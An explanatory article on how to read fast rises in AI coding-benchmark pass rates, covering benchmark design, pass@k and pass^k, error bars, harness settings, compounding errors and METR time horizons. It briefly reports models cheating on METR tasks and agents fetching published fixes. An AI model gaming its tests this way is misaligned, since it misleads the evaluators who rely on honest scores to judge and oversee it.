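# Why the pass rate of frontier AI models on hard coding tasks can jump within months, and how to read such jumps

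## What a pass rate measures

An AI model's pass rate on a set of programming tasks is the share it completes. AI companies and independent testers publish pass rates for most major new models, usually on a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. The pass rates of frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, have sometimes risen very fast on hard tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the rate on the 731 public tasks of the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In everyday work at Anthropic, the success rate of its Claude models on the staff's most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

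It is hard to say what could lie behind rises like these without knowing what happens in a single test, so that comes first.

### One task from start to finish

The data company Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro from the history of real software projects (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores every past version, and they call each saved change a commit. Scale AI looked for pairs of consecutive commits between which somebody had fixed a bug or added a feature. The AI model starts from the older version. The human programmer's changes to the test files become the tests for the task, and the programmer's other changes are the reference solution, or gold patch. The average gold patch has 107.4 lines across 4.1 files.

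One of the tasks comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every published book. Its import tool looked up book data at Amazon and at a service called ISBNdb, but often found little or nothing for books that had only a 13-digit ISBN. The task is to add Google Books as a fallback. The model receives the code as it stood before the change and a text in three parts. A problem statement describes the gap much as a user would report it. A list of requirements adds details that the tests depend on, such as that the code must log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns more than one match. An interface gives the names, locations, inputs and outputs of the new functions, such as `fetch_google_book` in `scripts/affiliate_server.py`. The tests call the functions by these names, so a correct solution that used different names would fail. When Deng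 and colleagues left out the requirements and the interface, the pass rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to open files and run programs for it. That software is called the harness (or scaffold in some sources), and the model and harness together make up an agent. The harness gives the model a few tools, here a command line, a file editor, a search function and a command for submitting the work. It carries out the model's requests and returns the results. On the Open Library task, an agent would probably search for the place where the Amazon lookup happens, read that file, write the new function, run it, read the error message and edit again. Deng and colleagues allowed at most 50 such turns. The run ends when the agent submits or hits a limit, and the result is a patch, the difference between the code at the start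 and at the end. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the same format for an earlier benchmark, where the input is a repository and an issue description and the output is a patch.

Then the marking software runs the hidden tests, which the agent has not seen. Some of them fail on the original code and should pass once the new feature works. Others passed before and should still pass, which shows that the patch has not broken anything else. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* counts a task as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. If a test checks for the warning, a patch that fetches the right data from Google Books but omits the warning scores zero, as an empty patch would. The pass rate is the number of resolved tasks divided by 731, so 23.3% means about 170 tasks and 80.3% about 587.

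### One attempt or several

Models choose their words partly at random, and an agent that passes a task today may fail it tomorrow. Suppose its chance on one particular task is 70% per attempt. Then its pass@1, the chance of success with a single attempt, is 70%. With three attempts there are two quite different things to report. One is pass@3, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The other is pass^3, the chance that all three do. If the attempts are independent,

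$$\text{pass@}3 = 1-(1-0.7)^3 = 97.3\%, \qquad \text{pass}^3 = 0.7^3 = 34.3\%.$$

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) applies these numbers to an agent that rebooks flights, where 34.3% is the chance of serving three customers in a row without a failure. The right measure depends on the use. Code-generation researchers adopted pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, because automatic tests can pick out one working program from many bad ones. Tests can't discard a bad attempt after an agent has cancelled a customer's ticket, so *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k for such cases.

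Nobody knows the true 70%, of course. A tester runs the task n times, counts c successes and estimates both measures from the count:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

These formulas from *τ-bench* average over every possible group of k attempts from the n actual ones. With seven successes in ten attempts, there are 120 possible groups of three. One group contains only failures and 35 contain only successes, which gives 99.2% for pass@3 and 29.2% for pass^3. The true values are 97.3% and 34.3%, but the errors cancel out over many repetitions. El Filali and Bedar use the simpler formula (c/n)^k for pass^k. It gives exactly 34.3% here but is too high on average, because a lucky count raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky count lowers it.

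The 70% arithmetic does not apply to a whole benchmark. A model that always solves 70 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 30 has a pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 of 70%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general result that if attempts share a hidden condition that affects the chance of success, pass^k is at least the average rate raised to the power k. Task difficulty is one such condition. Below, "pass rate" means pass@1, or the average over several attempts, which estimates pass@1.

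### Points and log-odds

Percentage points are a poor unit for pass rates near 0% or 100%. An increase from 50% to 51% only reduces failures from 50 to 49 per hundred tasks, but an increase from 98% to 99% halves them, and an increase from 1% to 2% doubles the number of successes.

Log-odds are a common way around this. They are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

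$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A pass rate of 50% has log-odds of zero, while lower rates have negative log-odds and higher rates have positive ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, the log-odds rose from −1.19 to +1.41, a gain of 2.6, which is 57 percentage points. The same gain in log-odds would raise a pass rate of 2% to about 21.5%, and one of 90% to about 99.2%, so a jump can look large partly because of where it starts.

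Log-odds are still an imperfect measure of how much a model has improved. They are undefined at pass rates of 0% and 100%. If faulty tests make some tasks impossible to pass, the highest achievable pass rate is below 100%, and log-odds understate gains near that limit.

### How much of a score is luck

A benchmark contains a few hundred tasks out of the countless ones that its builders could have picked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from that larger pool and asks how far the score would move with a different draw. For a pass rate p on n tasks, with one attempt each, the standard error is

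$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 80% on 731 tasks has a standard error of 1.5 points. Many newer benchmarks are much smaller. *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, includes a set of only 66 command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench 4.1. A score of 50% from a single run on 66 tasks has a standard error of 6.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the score, so it runs from 77% to 83% for the first score and from 38% to 62% for the second.

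Chance therefore can't explain a rise of 57 points on 731 tasks, but it could explain three or four points of that rise that someone credits to one particular change. *evalci* (2026) notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

Running each task several times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the luck in the choice of tasks. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second attempt removes a third of the variance, and no number of attempts removes more than two thirds. Artificial Analysis runs three attempts per task, which on Miller's assumption reduces the 6.2 points to about 4.6.

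The formula also understates the error when tasks come in groups. The 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro come from only 11 repositories, and Deng and colleagues found some repositories where every model stayed below 10% and others where certain models exceeded 50%. Miller's correction for grouped questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The factor may be different here, but 1.5 points is probably too small for a conclusion about code outside those 11 repositories. Published error margins may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

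Comparing two models is easier than measuring one, provided both attempt the same tasks. If the draw happened to include many easy tasks, both scores are too high, and most of the error disappears when one subtracts them. Miller writes this as

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B},$$

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across tasks. Say that model A solves 585 of the 731 tasks and model B solves 560, a lead of 3.4 points. From the two averages alone, the standard error of the lead is about 2.2 points, and the lead could easily be chance. Now suppose the task-by-task results are available, and that A solved 60 tasks that B missed while B solved 35 that A missed. The other 636 tasks came out the same for both and say nothing about which model is better. The standard error drops to 1.3 points, and the same lead is now 2.6 standard errors from zero. *On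 the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies this idea, in the form of the McNemar test, to see which tasks an agent gains or loses when its settings change. The catch is that outsiders can only do it if the tester publishes results for each task.

### What a score fixes besides the model

All of this concerns noise under constant conditions. Two scores published eight months apart rarely share their conditions, and no amount of statistics on the tasks will correct for that. El Filali and Bedar treat the harness as part of the measuring instrument, and the same goes for quite a few other settings:

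- The version of the tasks. Artificial Analysis revised its index seven times between May and November 2026, and in that time moved from Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1, then 4.0, then 4.1. Version 4.0 brought in harder tasks, so scores from before and after the switch don't belong on one line.
- The harness, which can shift the score of an unchanged model by several points or more, as the Center for AI Safety found on SWE-Bench Pro (CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).
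- Reasoning effort, the setting for how much computation a model may spend thinking before it acts. GPT-5 scored 23.3% on SWE-Bench Pro at medium effort and 25.9% at high effort, with the same caps on turns and cost.
- Limits on time, tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), money and hardware. The 25.9% belongs to runs with a ceiling of $2 per task. Deng and colleagues also list GPT-5 at high effort with 41.8% on the same 731 tasks, and the $2 ceiling is the only difference in conditions that they state. Hardware counts too. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and varied only the computing resources. The score was 6 points higher with no cap than with the tightest one. Modest extra headroom mostly prevented crashes, but beyond about three times the recommended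 amount, agents began to succeed with heavier methods, such as installing large software packages, that the tight limits had ruled out.
- Network access. CAIS blocks the main GitHub addresses and hides the project's later history, because an agent could otherwise find the real fix and copy it. Artificial Analysis leaves the network open and gives zero to attempts that fetched a published solution.
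- The number of attempts, and the treatment of those that go wrong. Artificial Analysis averages three and scores timeouts and blocked safety refusals as zero. A tester who left such attempts out would report a higher rate for the same agent.
- The grader. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but corrects checks that had rejected valid solutions. Anthropic's 76% involves no hidden tests: a Claude model reads each working session and decides whether the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections.

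*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that testers record most of these items for every run, so that later readers can trace a changed result to a changed setting. Few published scores come with such a full record. CAIS provides one of the more complete ones, including the 8 processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and 100 minutes that each task gets. Because these settings affect the score, Artificial Analysis describes each row of its results as "an agent variant, not a model". GPT-5's scores of 23.3% and 41.8% differ by 18.5 points, although the tasks and the model were the same.

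## How steady progress can produce a sudden rise

Even if a tester holds all of those settings fixed and the model gets only slightly better every month, its pass rate on hard tasks can rise sharply. A hard task takes many steps, and the hidden tests give a single mark for all of them together, so small gains at each step multiply.

### Many steps and one mark

Let p be the chance that an agent gets one step right. Assume for now that p is the same at every step, that the steps do not influence each other, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of completing a task of n steps is

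$$P = p^n.$$

With 98% accuracy per step, an agent completes a 100-step task 13% of the time. With 99% it is 37%, and with 99.5% it is 61%. A gain of 1.5 points per step becomes a gain of nearly 50 points on the task. How sudden the rise looks depends on the length of the task:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | 0% | 34 |
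| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 |
| 99.75% | 98% | 78% | 8% | 277 |

Each row has half the errors of the row above. If a developer moved down one row every four months, the pass rate over a year would rise from 82% to 98% on 10-step tasks and from 13% to 78% on 100-step tasks. On 1,000-step tasks, it would stay near zero until the last few months, and two more halvings of the errors would raise it to 29% and then 54%.

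Halving the error rate raises the success rate to roughly its square root, as in the move from 37% to 61%. One halving can therefore add at most 25 points, from 25% to 50%, and two can add at most 47, from 16% to 63%. By this formula, a rise of 50 points requires the error rate to fall by more than a factor of four.

The last column of the table comes from turning the question round and asking how long a task can be if the agent is to succeed with probability s. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives

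$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests with short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the length of task that an agent completes half the time, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 35 steps. Someone who tracks only accuracy per step therefore sees the gains shrink towards zero, even though the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling.

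### Do real models behave like this?

All three assumptions are doubtful for a coding agent. Sinha and colleagues tested how accuracy changes over a long run, using a deliberately simple task. The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn it receives one of the words, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the total. Since the experimenters supply both the plan and the knowledge, any failure must be in carrying out the plan.

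They ran seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer directly without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have reached that point after 69 turns. Larger models ran for longer without an error, even though the task needs no extra knowledge, and the improvement with size showed no sign of levelling off.

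So accuracy per turn does not stay constant. It may fall because models handle long inputs poorly, or because earlier mistakes in the input lead a model to make more, since its training rewards plausible continuations of a text. To separate the two effects, the experimenters rewrote the record of previous turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. With a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length does matter. Adding errors lowered it further. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 had almost no trouble with length over 100 turns, but errors in the record still reduced their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not affected by those errors, even when every previous answer was wrong.

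Reasoning also changed how much a model could do in a single turn. The experimenters searched for the largest number of words that each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the horizon formula, Gemini makes one error in about 540 steps and GPT-5 one in about 9,800. GPT-5's error rate per step is less than 0.2 percentage points lower, but it can complete tasks 18 times as long. This suggests that getting a model to reason more, through a change in training or settings, could produce a jump on long tasks while hardly affecting short ones. However, adding numbers isn't programming, and Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for real work.

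The experiment is less informative about how models repair mistakes. The paper acknowledges that models may correct themselves, but its measure of task success does not count corrections. When models were prompted to check the previous total at every turn, the Gemma models improved at first and then ran out of room for text, and the Qwen reasoning models hardly benefited.

A coding agent has better chances because it can run its program and read the error message. In the formula, if an agent with 98% accuracy per step notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 13% to 37%, the same as for an agent with 99% accuracy that repairs none. Agents seem to have plenty of room for such gains. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used a Claude model to read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake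 before the run failed, and in most of those, no agent acted on it. The runs were mostly on question-answering tasks, and because all of them failed, the 72% doesn't measure how often agents recover.

### Comparing a long task with its parts

If step accuracy varies, one can measure it instead of assuming it. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give the example of an agent that must make four independent repairs and succeeds on each 80% of the time when it starts from clean code. Multiplication predicts 0.8⁴, or 41%, for all four. If the agent in fact completes 41% of such tasks, the low score is ordinary compounding and needs no further explanation. If it completes only 10%, something about the long run makes the work harder: an earlier edit may have damaged the code, or the agent may have lost track of the goal. They call the logarithm of the ratio the horizon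 residual:

$$\Gamma_H = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}} = \ln\frac{0.41}{0.10} \approx 1.41.$$

A residual of zero means the parts account for the whole. The residual can be negative, for instance if the agent recovers from mistakes that would have ended a shorter test.

Either of two changes in a model could therefore raise its success on long tasks. If a new version of this agent makes 90% of single repairs instead of 80%, with an unchanged residual, its success on all four repairs rises from 10% to 16%. If the new version is no better at single repairs but is no longer hindered by its own history, its success rises from 10% to 41%. Anyone testing only single repairs would miss this larger improvement.

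None of the nine studies that Peng and colleagues compare in detail carries out the full procedure, but two on software come close. ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 bugs in 100 chains, has agents fix related bugs one after another. They fix 58.9% when each bug starts from correct code and 36.5% when they inherit their own earlier changes. Of the 663 later failures in the basic setting, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. On SWE-Milestone, scores are around 80% or higher for separate milestones, but the best score for continuous work on one codebase is 38%. Simple compounding may explain part of the SWE-Milestone gap, since nobody has multiplied the separate scores along the path the agent has to follow. A fresh start can also give the agent information it would otherwise have to find out, such as what the next stage is. The ChainSWE comparison looks more convincing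 because it corrects the earlier code and keeps the agent's place in the sequence.

### The dispute over all-or-nothing marking

In 2022 several researchers reported "emergent abilities" that small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from the scoring method. If a model must get all n digits of a sum right to score a point, and gets each digit right with probability p, its expected score is roughly pⁿ, which can rise sharply even when p improves steadily. When they gave credit for nearly correct answers, the sharp rises in GPT-3 models' arithmetic scores became smooth.

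Their reply did not rule out sudden changes in ability, and some later evidence suggests they occur. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text in training. On some tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a threshold, even when smooth measures were used. So the choice of scoring method explains some jumps, but probably not all.

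In NL2Repo-Bench, agents have to write 104 whole repositories. Peng and colleagues report that the best agent passes 40.2% of the tests on average, yet no agent completes more than five repositories. Both scores are useful. The average helps with forecasting because it shows progress long before complete solutions appear, while the number of completed repositories matters to a customer who needs working software. If that number rose sharply next year, the agents would suddenly become more useful to that customer, even if their skill had grown steadily.

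### METR's time horizon

It is hard to count the steps in a real programming task. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses the time that a skilled person needs instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR has 228 tasks in its current collection, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Software engineers attempt each one, typically about four times, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts (with a geometric mean). For 29% of tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's value. AI agents then attempt the same tasks repeatedly, and METR fits a curve for each model:

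$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t,$$

where t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability and β is the number of log-odds that the model loses each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It is not the time that the AI spends working.

One can recover β from two published horizons. At 50% the log-odds are 0 and at 80% they are ln 4, or 1.386. The number of doublings between the two horizons is log₂(T₅₀/T₈₀), so

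$$\beta = \frac{1.386}{\log_2(T_{50}/T_{80})}.$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, almost exactly two doublings apart, which makes β about 0.7. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first published 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. Those are 3.4 doublings apart, and β is only about 0.4. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists newer values from METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model | Task collection | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | β |
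|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | original | 59 min | 15 min | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | current | 4.9 h | 49 min | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | current | 5.9 h | 66 min | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | current | 12.0 h | 70 min | 0.41 |

The current collection uses the same method with more tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Switching to it left the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 almost unchanged but nearly doubled its 80% horizon, so the second digit of β doesn't mean much. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is also wide, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a single β for all models predicts unseen results better than a separate β for each model on eleven of twelve measures. The differences in β between models in the table may be mostly noise,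 and a range from 0.4 to 0.7 seems about right.

### What two doublings do to a pass rate

On METR's curve, when a model's time horizon doubles, it does as well on any task as it previously did on one half as long. Each doubling therefore adds β, the curve's slope, to the log-odds of success. A pass rate of 23% corresponds to log-odds of −1.21. If β is 0.4, two doublings add 0.8, raising the log-odds to −0.41 and the pass rate to 40%. If β is 0.7, they add 1.4, raising the log-odds to +0.19 and the pass rate to 55%.

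Two doublings in eight months is roughly the recent pace. METR's original paper found that time horizons doubled every seven months, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that they grow about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months, or 2.2 doublings in eight months. At the earlier pace, there would be about one doubling in that time.

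A steady trend can thus add 17 to 32 points to a score of 23% in eight months, with no breakthrough and no change in the test. It cannot easily add 50, because two doublings on this curve add at most 20 points with the low β and 34 with the high one, even when the score passes through 50% on the way. The rise on SWE-Bench Pro from 23% to 80% in eight months would take roughly four to six doublings.

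That calculation treats all tasks as equally long. If a benchmark mixes short and long tasks, the log-odds of its average score move by less than β per doubling, because the short tasks are already near 100% and the long ones are still near zero. The larger doubt is whether METR's curve has the right shape.

### How failures accumulate during a task

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve, pⁿ, where n is the number of minutes a task takes a human instead of the number of steps. In this model an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute, so its 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

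Under this model, the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 (ln 0.8/ln 0.5) times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the observed ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He took the fit as a hint that tasks consist of many parts, all of which must succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

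A statistical model without steps can produce a similar fit. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats the AI model and the task as two rated players, with the task's length as its strength. Taken literally, this makes the chance of success h/(h + t) for a horizon h and a task of length t. The 80% horizon is then exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, and β is ln 2, or 0.69. Both numbers match Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

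Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which is a standard tool for survival data. Its parameter k describes how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is smaller. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result and dropped the assumption of a constant rate. But the Weibull curve fits METR's data no better than METR's own curve does. The two curves nearly coincide in the middle but separate at the ends, where Ord notes that the 99% horizon is twenty times shorter on one than on the other.

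The choice of curve also affects the size of a jump. With a constant failure rate, two doublings of the horizon raise a 23% pass rate to 69%. With a Weibull curve and k = 0.6, they raise it to 53%, which is within the range from METR's curve.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found a flaw in the inference from these curves. If each task has a constant failure rate, low for some tasks and high for others, the agent passes some short tasks of both kinds, but the long tasks it passes are almost all ones with low rates. Its overall success rate therefore falls more slowly with task length than a single constant failure rate would predict. The average looks like a falling failure rate even though the rate doesn't fall during any task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao proves that curves like METR's, however precise the data, are compatible even with failure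 rates that rise during every task.

Repeated runs of the same task show how much the tasks differ, which let Zhao estimate k separately from the mixture of tasks. In METR's original data, the estimated k was above 1 for all five frontier models. The current data are less clear. The estimate was clearly above 1 for three of the five frontier models that allowed the strictest comparison, and for none of ten when the analysis used only tasks that people had been timed on. The estimates also rest on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, most importantly that repeated runs are independent. A k above 1 could mean that errors pile up during the work, but it could also mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people.

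On either reading, the pass rate on a single task can change far more abruptly than METR's average curve suggests. The median of Zhao's main estimates on the current data corresponds to a k of about 1.5. With that value, two doublings of the horizon raise a task's pass rate from 23% to 83%. The average over METR's collection rises much less because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. The same improvement in a model could therefore raise the pass rate by 60 points on a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally difficult, but by only 20 or 30 on a more varied one. This is probably the strongest argument that steady improvement can explain a very large rise, but it depends on an uncertain k and on the tasks being similarly difficult.

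### How firm the horizons are

A model's time horizon can also jump after a small gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty with a flexible curve, and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30, which is more than three doublings, while its pass rates barely change. Raising the horizon tenfold from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain.

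METR has too few long tasks. The tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the best models now complete many of the longer ones it has added. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that the results become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models complete more of the longest tasks. Correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

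How testers score cheating has a much larger effect. METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. Counting such runs as failures gives the lowest success rate, leaving them out gives a higher one, and counting them as successes gives the highest. The longest horizon is more than 4.5 doublings above the shortest, which equals over sixteen months of progress at tenfold growth a year.

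## Success on some attempts and success on every attempt

A model's pass rate can also rise because the model fails less often on tasks it could already solve sometimes, even if it can't solve any new ones. A tester who runs each task only once can't tell this kind of improvement from an ability to solve new tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. On each attempt, Model A has a 40% chance of solving any of 60 tasks and no chance on the rest. Model B has a 90% chance on the same 60 tasks and no chance on the rest. Model C has a 60% chance on 90 tasks and no chance on the other 10.

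| Model | Tasks it can solve | Chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40% | 24% | 55% | 0.6% |
| B | 60 | 90% | 54% | 60% | 35% |
| C | 90 | 60% | 54% | 89% | 7% |

B and C both score 30 points higher than A on pass@1, so that metric alone doesn't distinguish them. But B can't solve any task that A can't. Given five attempts, A already solves nearly all of the 60 tasks, so B's pass@5 is hardly higher. B's pass^5 is much higher, because A almost never solves a task five times in a row, while B does so on about a third of the benchmark.

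The pass rate is a product of two quantities,

$$\text{pass@}1 = R \times q,$$

where R is the share of tasks that the model can solve at all (its reach) and q is its average chance on those tasks. Going from A to B multiplies q by 2.25 and leaves R alone. Going from A to C multiplies each by 1.5, with the same total. Someone who can check results automatically and try again would prefer C, and someone who leaves the agent to work unattended would prefer B.

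Log-odds don't separate the two either. B's log-odds are 2.6 higher than A's on each of the 60 tasks where they differ, which happens to equal the whole rise on SWE-Bench Pro. The log-odds of B's overall score are only 1.3 higher, because the other 40 tasks didn't change.

### Estimating reach and reliability from a few runs

With only a few runs per task, the formulas for pass@k and pass^k can give extreme results. For example, if a model solves a task in three of five runs, the estimates are 100% for pass@3 and 10% for pass^3 (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*).

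Such estimates are still right on average, but treating the observed success rate as the true chance produces a large bias with so few runs. With five runs and a true chance of 60%, this shortcut overestimates pass^3, giving 30.0% on average when the true value is 21.6%. With five runs and a true chance of 40%, it underestimates pass@3, giving 70.0% on average when the true value is 78.4%. Both errors make the model look more consistent than it is.

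The formulas also apply only to complete, separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating the individual tests of one attempt as if they were separate attempts. A patch that passes four of its ten tests has failed the task, but entering those counts into the pass@5 formula gives 97.6%. The paper offers little support for its claim that this mistake is current practice, and most of its numbers come from simulated agents.

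Whether a model can solve a task at all is harder to estimate than how reliably it solves it, because a model that has failed every attempt so far may still succeed on a later one. Three failures are very weak evidence that a task is out of reach, since a model with a 63% chance of success on each attempt still fails three times in a row 5% of the time. A model with a 45% chance fails five times in a row equally often, and one with a 14% chance fails twenty times in a row equally often.

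### Repeated attempts at coding tasks

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents three attempts at each of 284 tasks from 18 open-source projects. The agents answer questions about a codebase in 124 of the tasks, write tests in 90, and refactor code (restructure it without changing what it does) in 70. Automatic checks mark part of the work, and a Claude model marks the rest against a list of yes-or-no criteria.

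Scores fell by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the highest pass@1, 43.5%, and a pass^3 of 29.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a pass@1 of 31.6% and a pass^3 of 14.4%. Inconsistent grading by the judge may explain a small part of this inconsistency. When the judge graded the same answers five times, its grades agreed on 99.2% of criteria, but a codebase question has about ten criteria and an answer must meet all of them. If the disagreements are spread evenly, roughly one answer in twelve has a criterion on which the judge's grades differ.

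SWE Atlas also reports results for GPT-5.3 Codex and the newer GPT-5.4 in the same harness at the same reasoning effort. Pass@1 rose from 37.4% to 43.5%, and pass^3 rose from 24.3% to 29.2%. Tasks that GPT-5.4 solved on all three attempts account for 29.2 points of its pass@1, and tasks it solved once or twice account for the other 14.3. The tasks in this second group make up 21% of the benchmark if it solved each of them twice and 43% if it solved each once, so its pass@3 must lie between 51% and 72%. The same reasoning puts GPT-5.3 Codex between 44% and 64%. Because these ranges overlap, pass@1 and pass^3 aren't enough to determine whether GPT-5.4 solved more tasks at least once. Raghavendra and colleagues show pass@3 in a chart, but even exact values wouldn't reveal whether the two models solved the same tasks.

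This requires the counts for each task, which Hamdi and colleagues report. Their 17 tasks come from finite element analysis, in which engineers calculate how a part bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small elements. The model receives a function's name and a detailed description, and its code's output must match a reference solution's on every test input. Fifteen models attempted each task five times, writing each answer in a single response without running any code. Six of them then repeated all the runs in two harnesses that let them run and revise their code: SimpleAgent, which the researchers wrote, and the open-source OpenHands.

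The paper found that most of the gains from these harnesses came on tasks the model already solved sometimes. This finding compares results for the same model, not successive models. Out of 102 combinations of model and task, SimpleAgent raised the success count on 31 where the model had already succeeded at least once and on 10 where it had never succeeded. For OpenHands, the numbers were 22 and 9.

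Some of those "newly solved" tasks are probably luck. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task fails all of its first five attempts 59% of the time, and in 41% of those cases it succeeds at least once in the next five. Comparing rises with falls gives a rough check, because without any real change, tasks should drop to zero as often as they rise from it. With SimpleAgent, 10 combinations rose from zero and only one fell to zero, which looks like a real gain in what the models can solve. With OpenHands, nine rose and five fell, which is much weaker evidence. Four of those five falls came from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and at least one happened because Kimi K3 used up its tokens in all five runs on a task that it had always solved in a single response.

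Individual models gained in different ways. In SimpleAgent, DeepSeek V4 Flash doubled its pass@1 from 32.9% to 65.9%, although the model itself was unchanged. Its pass@3 rose from 49.4% to 80.0% and its pass^3 from 14.1% to 53.5%, so it solved more tasks at least once and also solved more tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass@3 rose by 10 points in the same harness, but its pass^3 stayed at about 38%.

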